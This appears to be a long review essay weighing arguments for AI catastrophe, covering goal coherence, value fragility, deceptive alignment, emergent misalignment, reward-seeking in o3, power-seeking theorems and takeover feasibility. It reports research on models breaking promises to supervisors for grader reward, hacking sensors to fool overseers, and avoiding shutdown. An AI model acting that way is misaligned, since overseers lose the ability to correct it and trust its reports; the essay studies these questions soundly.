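The results are good evidence that models can develop consistent preferences without anyone designing them in, but weaker evidence that models have goals. The models only stated preferences, and a system can rank 500 events consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The method also can't detect Thornley's preferential gaps, since a model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if it has no preference. To find the gaps, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers changed.

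On longer tasks the evidence points the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times, in most of their tests, and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its typical answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers:

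error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes are entirely random has an incoherence of 1. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions need more reasoning, which might explain this, but long attempts were also much more incoherent than short attempts at the same question. The long and short attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, and that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expected future failures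 to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That forecast goes beyond the measurements. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, and larger models made fewer errors overall. A model can therefore become more reliable even as its remaining mistakes become more random. Giving the same wrong answer to a science question every time is more like having a misconception than pursuing a goal. The tests also covered models from 2025, none of which was trying to take control.

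The study does give some support to Grace's doubts about how fast coherence develops, since more capable models were not reliably more coherent. But it also illustrates the second of her three routes, in which the makers correct the incoherence. Models became less incoherent when the researchers combined several of a model's answers or gave it a larger budget for reasoning, and developers who want a dependable product have good reason to do both.

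## Would trained systems get the wrong goals, and would a small error be fatal?

If an AI can't get its first goals from coherence, it has to get them from the people who design and train it. Training is never perfect, so the AI's goals will almost certainly differ a little from what its developers intended. Grace pointed out that this difference alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe. She used the letter d for the distance between the goals developers train for and the goals the AI learns. The danger depends on how large d is likely to be and how large it can get before it causes a disaster.

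### How much error is too much?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that even a small error would be enough to ruin the future, which will be almost worthless unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. His picture of success was a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like people and want things people can't imagine. But without values inherited from humans, he expected the future to be dull.

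His main example was boredom. An AI with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition could find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another AI might value the feeling of helping a friend, but not care whether any friend was really helped. The Alignment Forum's entry on *complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

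Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent being need not get bored, because exploration is useful only up to a point. He expected most utility maximisers to look for alternatives until further searching wasn't worthwhile, and then to repeat the best thing they had found. He considered the human wish for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. He thought there was more than one value whose loss would ruin everything, but he didn't claim this of every value.

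Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples all remove a whole component of human values rather than getting the components slightly wrong. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But AI systems that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace looked at computer-generated portraits, and almost none had an obviously abnormal shape. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guessed that writing values down had seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people had kept the conclusion that values are fragile after deep learning changed the method.

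She also argued that human values cover a region rather than a single point that an AI has to hit, because people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. Even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside this region, Grace saw no reason to expect a worse future than one decided by other people. Incentives can also keep agents in line when their values fall somewhat outside the region, which is how society deals with most of its worst members. She expected incentives to work less well on very capable AIs, but still to some extent.

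A reader of Yudkowsky's original post had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same variety. The reader thought that even a future that preserved human values might horrify many people, though it would still be better than paperclips. This is a problem for the fragility argument, because if a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future, letting other people decide the future should be nearly as frightening as letting an AI decide it. Grace thought that anyone who believes this has more general problems to worry about than AI. Another reader agreed that relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would lead to a dull universe, but thought that only an agent with an overwhelming lead over everybody else could pursue a goal so relentlessly. On that view, fragility is a danger mainly in the classic scenario, where a single AI has already gained such a lead.

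### Small on average, large in the wrong place

Jenner and Treutlein agreed with Grace about one kind of small error. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let U′(s) be the value the AI assigns to it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε:

|U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ ε for every outcome s

The AI can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε, so the outcome it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If it scores every possible future to within one point on a 100-point scale, people lose at most two points.

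Jenner and Treutlein worried about a different kind of error. They expected a learned goal to be nearly perfect in ordinary situations that people understand, and completely wrong in some others. Suppose an AI correctly scores all but one of a million possible futures, and the exception is worthless but gets the top score of 100. The average error is about a ten-thousandth of a point, but the AI will choose the worthless future.

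Jenner and Treutlein gave the example of an AI that hacks all the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything seems fine when it isn't. People who judge by the sensors will approve, and an AI trained on their approval will learn that hacking the sensors is good. Grace had said that d gets smaller with more data, but more data won't fix this error because people would make the same mistake in every new example. Jenner and Treutlein therefore thought the finite number of examples was a lesser problem than the lack of any reward that distinguishes what is good from what only looks good.

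They also questioned the comparison with faces. A face generator produces more examples of what it was trained on, but people will want AI to do things nobody has done before. The obvious way to do that is to have the AI search for whatever scores highest. However, searching for the image that a face-recognition program scores as most face-like does not produce a face.

The danger therefore depends on how hard the AI searches as well as on the size of the error. A system that compares millions of plans and picks the one with the highest score might find the one bad future in a million, which a household robot that runs on reflexes would never come across. So Grace's reply to Yudkowsky works well for the weaker systems she thought customers would want, but less well for systems given the hard objectives Jenner and Treutlein expected people to set.

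### Are goals and ability built together?

Yudkowsky liked to ask how one could get a superintelligent system to put a strawberry on a plate without blowing up the world. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that this question, like the paperclip story, wrongly assumes that people would build the superintelligence first and give it a goal afterward. He thought that making a system more capable and giving it the right goals were usually the same work. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the thermostat act as if its goal were a steady temperature, and enables it to keep one.

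His main example was a robot that cleans houses as well as a human cleaner:

1. The developers write a line of code that rewards the robot, in a simulation, for reducing the amount of dust.
2. The robot learns to throw away valuable objects that happen to be dusty, and to rip open couch cushions to get at the dust inside.
3. The developers add a rule about which objects to throw away, but no simple line of code captures the difference between rubbish and a possession.
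4. They turn to other methods. A person might rate the robot's behaviour while a program learns to predict the ratings, or the program might watch a human cleaner and work out what she cares about.

The methods in the last step come from alignment research. Until they work, the developers have only a useless machine that wrecks simulated living rooms, and they will notice this long before it becomes what Garfinkel called a "superintelligent dust destroyer". He concluded that the classic argument was wrong to imagine safety researchers racing to find a safe goal for AI before it becomes too capable. If developers can't build a useful system without progress on alignment, a lack of progress delays the system too. Training on human ratings later became a standard part of turning language models into products, as one would expect from this argument.

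Lempel asked whether the example worked only because cleaning is a narrow task. Garfinkel didn't think so. He imagined adding abilities to the robot one at a time, so that it also went to the shops, answered email and eventually helped to plan military invasions, and he saw no point at which its goals and abilities would start to develop separately.

He did see a problem with tasks whose results are hard to judge. Suppose developers want an AI that plans cities, an example he took from Christiano. A simple reward won't produce a usable planner, and neither will copying a hundred well-planned cities, so the developers again need better alignment methods. They might improve those methods enough to get a system that acts roughly as a human planner would, but not enough to give it quite the right goals. Its plans would look sensible, and the harm might be too subtle for anyone to notice. Garfinkel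 called this an "unhappy valley". He also conceded that somebody who wanted to cause destruction might keep training the dust destroyer.

The valley is a large concession. The robot example is reassuring because anyone can see a ripped cushion, but people will most want advanced AI for work they can't easily check. Garfinkel's argument does show that developers are unlikely to be surprised by an AI with an absurd goal, such as making paperclips. It is much less reassuring about an AI whose goal is to produce plans that people approve of.

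### Understanding what people want

Bostrom spent about ten pages of *Superintelligence* on commands that go wrong when a machine takes them too literally, such as an order to make people happy. Garfinkel doubted that training would produce such a literal-minded machine. He argued that a system that learns from examples of people responding to requests, or from feedback on its own responses, will learn the common-sense meaning of a request. Language models have proved him right, because they usually understand what a user means.

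But Jenner and Treutlein wrote that an AI might understand human values and know that it wasn't acting on them. This knowledge wouldn't change its behavior unless developers had found a way to make it pursue its best understanding of what people wanted, rather than some substitute it had picked up in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right. When the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so testing on such levels cannot tell them apart. This is a case of inner misalignment, since the reward itself was correct.

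Garfinkel had noticed that AI systems mostly became incompetent in unfamiliar conditions. A self-driving car trained on good roads might veer off an icy one, and a program trained to complete English sentences would do badly on Spanish ones. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training might produce a "mesa-optimiser", a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. In new conditions, such a system could remain competent but pursue a goal its developers had never intended.

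The worst case in their analysis is deceptive alignment, in which the system pursues the intended goal during training only to protect a different one. Ordinary machine learning could produce a treacherous turn this way. They gave three conditions for deceptive alignment: the system has to care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it behaves badly, and expect that threat to end. A system with only short-term goals would fail the first.

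Grace accepted that deceptive alignment would make d unacceptably large, since a system that is only pretending to be aligned could have almost any goal. She claimed that d is probably small if training avoids deceptive alignment, but Jenner and Treutlein pointed out that she had given no argument that it would. That leaves a large gap in her case. They didn't show that deception was likely either, and said only that they expected inner misalignment to be a big problem without specific countermeasures.

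### What goals does training instil?

Later experiments made it possible to check some of these claims. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a set of questions they had selected on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.

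Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is evidence against the idea that a small change in training produces an equally small change in goals, because training the model on one bad programming habit affected its answers on unrelated subjects. However, Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model on bad behaviour, most of its answers were still acceptable, and the hostile ones were easy to spot. The model also seems to have learned from the assistant's apparent intentions in the examples, which were all that differed in the security-class version.

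Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its results on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The trained model was also harder to corrupt by telling it to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models, and suspected that their training data was not good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve.

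Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model had a goal that ordinary tests can't reveal. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is a high score from the grader, the automatic process that marks its work, behave the same as long as the grader rewards the right things. To distinguish the two goals, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion at all costs and OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

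They did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on the reward it expected. The researchers also ran 14 programming tests on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. But its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little,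 so it had not just become more suggestible.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the product customers used. The tests covered only programming, and they can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a single course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking is not inevitable.

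The o3 result supports a modified form of Garfinkel's argument. Goals and ability did develop together, but the goals followed what the grader rewarded, which was not always what the developers wanted. Computers can also check code automatically, so o3 could become very good at programming without anyone first solving the ripped-cushions problem.

Other researchers have tried to explain why training makes such traits more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.4. If training made answers more common in proportion to their reward, 60% of the next round of answers would be flattering. This could happen even if the grader ignored flattery and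 the flattering answers happened to be more accurate. In a simulation, a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared in any answer could not spread.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a broader framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures how much each pressure in training contributes to a trait becoming more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training methods. Because the framework measures changes in behaviour, it can't by itself show whether a model has a goal. For reward-seeking, however, it leads to the prediction that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many different settings.

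*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. If training includes a hundred kinds of task, a habit that suits only one of them earns a reward only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward on all of them. In the model, this reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if the training was varied enough.

If this holds for real systems, it limits Grace's hope that more data will make d smaller. Developers who find that an AI is running to the right can move the coin, so that the AI has to learn to pursue the coin itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that this can't correct a reward-seeker, because it will also succeed on the new levels.

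## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power over people?

An AI that wants a high score from its grader doesn't obviously want to rule the world. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis connects the two, because power helps with nearly any goal. But the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom goes from saying power would be useful to an AI to saying the AI would pursue it, which doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow is not likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

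In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that he finds money useful and hopes his employer will keep paying him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Wanting some power also doesn't mean wanting all of it. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim that power would help with most goals, but the basic case needs the much stronger claim that a capable AI would probably try to take enough power to disempower humanity for good.

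### Counting possible goals

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel described how people often get from the weak claim to the strong one. They reason that advanced AI will pursue some goal very effectively, that most goals pursued that effectively involve harming people, and that there is therefore a good chance we will build AI that harms people. He objected that this argument predicts a technology by counting its possible designs, when the prediction should depend on whether the process that produces the design favours harmless ones. An aeroplane with 100 windows has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and closed windows, and only one of them has every window closed, but airlines don't fly with windows open. Similarly, most of the preferences a person could have about the matter in a room would involve tearing everything in it apart, but evolution didn't give people preferences like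 that.

Garfinkel thought that AI development would favour goals that don't lead an AI to seek power over people. Engineers would notice problems in earlier systems, and they would have little use for a capable system with absurd goals. He also pointed out that training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in small steps, and a small step usually changes behaviour only slightly. An AI that kills people for their atoms seemed to him very different from one that does roughly what its developers want. He said he was no expert on this. The later experiment with insecure code is some evidence against his view.

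Counting possible goals would be more reasonable if training left an AI's goals more or less arbitrary. Garfinkel expected most safety researchers to reply that it does, and to support this with the comparison to evolution that Ngo also used. Garfinkel suggested that our ancestors may have evolved simpler goals, such as food and sex, because they couldn't understand the idea of passing on genes. Lempel added that acting on simple goals also takes less effort than working everything out from first principles. An AI might pick up crude substitute goals for the same reasons, though longer and more varied training might eventually replace them with the intended one. But Lempel also noted that people's goals still have a lot to do with reproduction. So although the comparison is a good reason to expect an AI's goals to be somewhat wrong, it does little to show that they would be random.

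### What would a takeover cost?

Grace objected that taking over is too hard to be worth attempting for most goals. She gave the example of wanting some good romance. Control of the universe would probably help if she could get it without effort, but it is so hard to get that seeking it for this purpose is laughable. She thinks the same is true of virtually every human goal. An AI might find takeover easier, since it may be better able to defeat humanity and to survive without human civilisation. But it would have to be so much easier that takeover went from laughable to the best available plan. Grace imagined AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. People might buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone would never be the best way to sell more.

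One of Grace's readers replied that even an AI that wanted much less than the universe might have reason enough to destroy humanity. That is true, but the AI would still have to defeat humanity, and Grace was asking what that would take.

Gallow questioned whether the cost of seeking power falls as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the cost would be low for a superintelligent AI is assuming something about what it wants. This seems right about time and effort, but the risk of failure is also part of the cost, and a more capable AI would be less likely to fail.

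Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggested that an AI might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compared it to states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in other countries. But states also have rivals who would fight back, so the comparison is less reassuring about an AI that has none.

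An AI may also have little reason to seek power if its goal is short-term, because gathering resources takes time. Grace noted that someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess. In Gallow's example, an AI wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and acquiring resources or advanced technology would delay it. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so Grace saw only a limited economic reason to train AI to have very long-term goals, though she allowed that such goals might arise by accident. The reader who had replied about modest goals also objected that a very powerful AI could do far more in a year than people can, so even a fairly short-term goal might leave time for a takeover. This is a good reply for an AI that runs a company for several years, but not for one that is fetching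 milk.

### Carlsmith's narrower claim

Carlsmith avoided some of these objections by limiting his claim to APS systems, which are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would allow them to do. This leaves out Shah's twitching robot and Grace's household robot that runs on reflexes. He argued that if such a system pursues faulty objectives in ways its makers didn't intend, it will generally have a reason, "other things equal", to gain and keep power. He added that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition" (both phrases are quoted in Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

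That supports the weak claim, but "other things equal" sets aside the drawbacks that Grace was worried about. *Instrumental Convergence*, a more recent defence on the website If Anyone Builds It, has the same gap. It compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. But fuel is easy to buy, so drivers don't take over refineries to make sure they have enough.

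### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and studied agents that always take the actions that earn the most reward.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and stay in corner A or corner B. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. Suppose the three places have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. There are six possibilities:

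| Shutdown | Corner A | Corner B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |

The agent does best by avoiding shutdown in four cases out of six, and the same is true for any three different rewards. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Their own example has a second room, making four places to stay, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that at least three-quarters of the arrangements then favour avoiding shutdown. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

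Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts perfectly, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Either corner of the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

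Turner and colleagues gave equal weight to every way of distributing any given set of rewards among the states, so their theorems don't depend on an estimate of which goals real AI systems will have. They acknowledged that some of these distributions are more likely in practice, because designers try to choose good rewards. They also noted that trained systems rarely act perfectly, and that most real tasks don't let an agent see everything relevant. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they only conjectured that it would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

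One of their own examples illustrates Grace's objection. An agent can take a route that keeps three final states open, with a power of 3/4, or a more direct route to two of those states, with a power of 2/3. The direct route is better for two-thirds of random goals, because the extra option isn't worth the detour.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the strong claim. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states that an AI can move between but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Suppose Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two corners. If all ten rewards are different, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight of every ten arrangements, so by the same reasoning most AIs would choose to go there.

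If that were right, developers could remove the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated AI would see little difference between counting sheep forever and shutting down. But someone who gives this reply can no longer conclude much from the number of states. The original result also depended on counting shutdown as one state and the room as two.

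Thorstad's next example is closer to Garfinkel's aeroplane. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of ways to assign the values that would favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent AI could learn from imperfect training that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

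Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. An AI that resists shutdown would be harder to stop if it tried to take over, but it might have no reason to try. In the theorems, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. Disempowering people might also reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

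Thorstad applies similar reasoning to the informal argument that misaligned AI will seek power. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. An AI would be dangerous only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that it would disempower people to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused, and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

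This is good evidence that language models understand such a request, but weak evidence about how an AI would act if it could gain something. The version of o3 that broke a promise when it expected a reward for breaking it might have condemned the same behaviour if asked, though breaking a promise is much less extreme than seeking control of the world.

Thorstad's paper shows that the leading arguments don't prove the strong claim, which could still be true. His answer to the theorems also assumes that training will give an AI reasonably decent values, which people who worry about misalignment doubt. The disagreement about power is therefore largely about goals. The usefulness of power makes bad enough goals more dangerous, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals will be bad.

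### What follows if goals are random?

Gallow accepted for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random, and asked which choices this would make more likely. In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely. When there are more acts, or a series of choices, Gallow found that the AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later.

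The tendency to avoid chance is a matter of averages. Suppose the AI's desire for each outcome varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ. If an act leads to outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

For an act with one certain outcome this is σ, and for an act with four equally likely outcomes it is σ/2. The good and bad outcomes of a gamble tend to cancel out, so a certain outcome is more likely to be extremely good or bad than a gamble is on average. The best of several options is usually an extreme one, so it is more often a certain outcome.

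Gallow found no such tendency towards survival, better technology or more resources. A highly disruptive AI might even leave more to chance by surviving than by destroying itself. Gallow's results differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because the agents in the theorems care only about which states they are in, while Gallow's AI can also care about how it gets there. An AI that likes calculating digits of pi, for example, might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn people into raw materials. Shah had used the same freedom to describe a twitching robot as a utility maximiser.

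Even the tendency to preserve goals is disputed. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Tarsney replied to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier work on the theorems, and defended what he called a "grain of truth" in the thesis. He measured an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles between them. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

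Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so which option is better depends on the goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which guarantees a good result, than with the second, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second option, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

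He also pointed out that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone else suggests, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

The thesis is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thought most utility maximisers with that chance would seek such power, unless they could already expect a very good result without it or stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a world with many strong competitors, where even the most powerful could not expect anything like total control, he thought the thesis might have relatively little predictive value.

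## Could AI outmatch humanity as a whole?

Tarsney's argument leaves open whether any AI would ever have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The usual reason for thinking one would is the second species argument, which extends Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo argued that people control the world by running complex societies and using advanced technology, and that AIs would eventually be better than people at the tasks this involves. If those AIs didn't want to obey, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

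In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that the most succinct argument for AI risk is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He said he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the subject. But he also thought it was very far from airtight, and he had already given some reasons in his 2021 report. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. A single uneducated person without help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI.

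AI Impacts adds that domination doesn't always end in extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is only mildly reassuring, because colonial powers usually needed the people they ruled, and an advanced AI might not need humans.

### A genius in the stone age

Grace objected that the argument is wrong about where human power comes from. She imagined Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of the people who lived between Alice's time and his, who shared and saved their discoveries. He also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, while Alice can hope for an occasional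 meeting of several tribes at most. Grace added that geniuses live much like everybody else in their own society.

Grace concluded that human-level intelligence is worth almost nothing on its own: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." To match the power of a modern genius, an AI would also need what the genius gets from society. It could probably get most of the knowledge by reading the internet, though some of it is in people's habits, or in factories whose owners couldn't explain how everything works. Grace guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. If so, her correction might not change the final outcome much.

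Grace thought that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, so she put their error at a factor of about a hundred thousand. An AI twice as clever as anyone alive could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but it wouldn't get technology twice as good.

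She expected such an AI to sell its work, for the same reason that a household takes jobs instead of trying to build its own stock of science. The results would go to society, and the wages would probably go to the AI's owners, since an AI doesn't need to be paid to work. The AI might still gain a little influence, for example by writing advertisements that satisfied the client while slightly furthering its own goals.

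### A hundred thousand copies

Ngo had made a similar point about human power in *AGIs as collectives* (2020), but he found it less comforting. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees because millions of humans built up a culture together, not because any single human was clever enough to take over the world. Ngo expected AIs to be able to do the same. Anyone who trained one AGI would have a strong incentive to run many copies of it and, if the copies were doing research, to let them share what they found. The copies could also reorganise how they worked together, which is much easier than redesigning a brain.

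This is a good reply to the Manhattan Project example, because a developer with enough computers could staff a project of that size with copies of one system. But the danger then comes from a group of AIs rather than a single one. Ngo thought a group would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work, since its members might have different goals. However, competition between members could make the group more dangerous, much as competition between companies makes people more dangerous to chimpanzees.

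Carlsmith acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, for which he thanked Grace and Garfinkel. He accepted that his simple warning about building agents more intelligent than people might be misleading, because the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. He replied that AIs can form groups and use technology too, but added that the warning might require AI that automates more of human thought than his definition of advanced capability did. His definition only requires a system to outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or persuasion. An AI that was brilliant at strategy but depended on people for everything else would be in a much weaker position than a second species.

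### Problems nobody could solve

Grace allowed that one mind could overtake all of humanity in some fields, such as mathematics. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then human society can't solve a 10 either. The first AI that can solve one would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would have surpassed everyone put together.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* that its AI system of that name had done something close to this on a narrow problem. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of the same kind, which follows from an algorithm that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. So AI can already go beyond what a whole profession has achieved, even though no one would yet describe it as a second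 species.

Mathematics, however, is unusually favourable to a single powerful mind. Only a few people can work on a given hard problem, and almost all the work is thinking. A computer can check the result, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Mathematicians have also published centuries of results for an AI to build on, so even here success depends partly on the shared stock of knowledge Grace described. Taking control of a country requires money, equipment and the cooperation of many people, and opponents change their plans in response, whereas AlphaEvolve had no opponents when it found a way to save a multiplication. The discovery also gave the system no power of its own. Google DeepMind published it, and any prestige or income went to the company, roughly as Grace expected for the products of AI labour.

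### People with tools

Another problem with comparing AI to a person is that people's tools improve too. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 using an image generator. Grace therefore wanted to compare AI agents with people who have equally advanced AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own. If the difference was small, AI agents would gain power slowly, and governments could more easily offset their advantage by subsidising human involvement or putting AI at a disadvantage in the economy.

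Grace saw three advantages an agent might keep over a tool. Developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool, because training kept producing agents. An agent could also take the final goal into account at every stage of a job. And it would be smoother to use, just as people who are good at mental arithmetic do sums more often than people who have to find a calculator. Grace thought this last advantage mattered mostly for small, quick tasks. People who are good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but they don't seem to make much better decisions about mortgages, because anyone will find a calculator for a mortgage.

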